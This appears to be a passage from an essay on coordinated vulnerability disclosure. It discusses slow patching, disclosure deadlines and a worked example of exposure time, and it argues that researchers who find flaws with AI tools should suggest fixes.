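Owners can be slow to install available patches. Mondoo's *Disclosure vacuum is a remediation vacuum in disguise* reports that 12,000 installations of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, remained exposed for seven months after a flaw received a CVE, a patch and a public advisory. Mondoo sells help with fixing vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in presenting slow repairs as the main problem. But independent notification trials found a similar pattern, with most owners doing nothing even after they received a message.

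Shorter deadlines for owners also have limits. When US officials considered giving federal agencies three days to install some patches, a practitioner told Information Security Buzz that this would be too fast for organisations that still patch by hand. The median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Aspen Digital.

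Suppose an owner needs 43 days to repair a server after learning of a flaw, and attackers start using the flaw one day after publication. If the owner learns of it only at publication, the server is exposed for 42 days, whatever the publication date. A private warning 30 days before publication cuts the exposure to 12 days. If attackers find the flaw on their own ten days after the warning, the exposure is 33 days, still less than the 42 days if the researcher had published at once.

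This calculation depends on the private warning reaching the owner. If it goes to a dead email address, the 30-day delay gives the owner no head start, while attackers can still find the flaw. The objection to staged disclosure is therefore strongest for small projects that have no working contact and whose flaws AI tools can easily rediscover. In these cases, a researcher can set a short deadline, ask the hosting company or registry to act, and then publish steps users can take to protect themselves, without including a working attack.

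Researchers can also reduce maintainers' work by suggesting a fix. Lucas Holt argued on a security mailing list in April 2026 that people who use AI to find flaws and then go public should at least use it to suggest a patch. Stanley (2026), who maintains large open-source projects and coordinates their vulnerability reports, agreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. A suggested patch still needs checking, and Project Zero has seen first attempts that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. For a missing login, the researcher may only need to tell the owner which setting to change and how to test that it worked.
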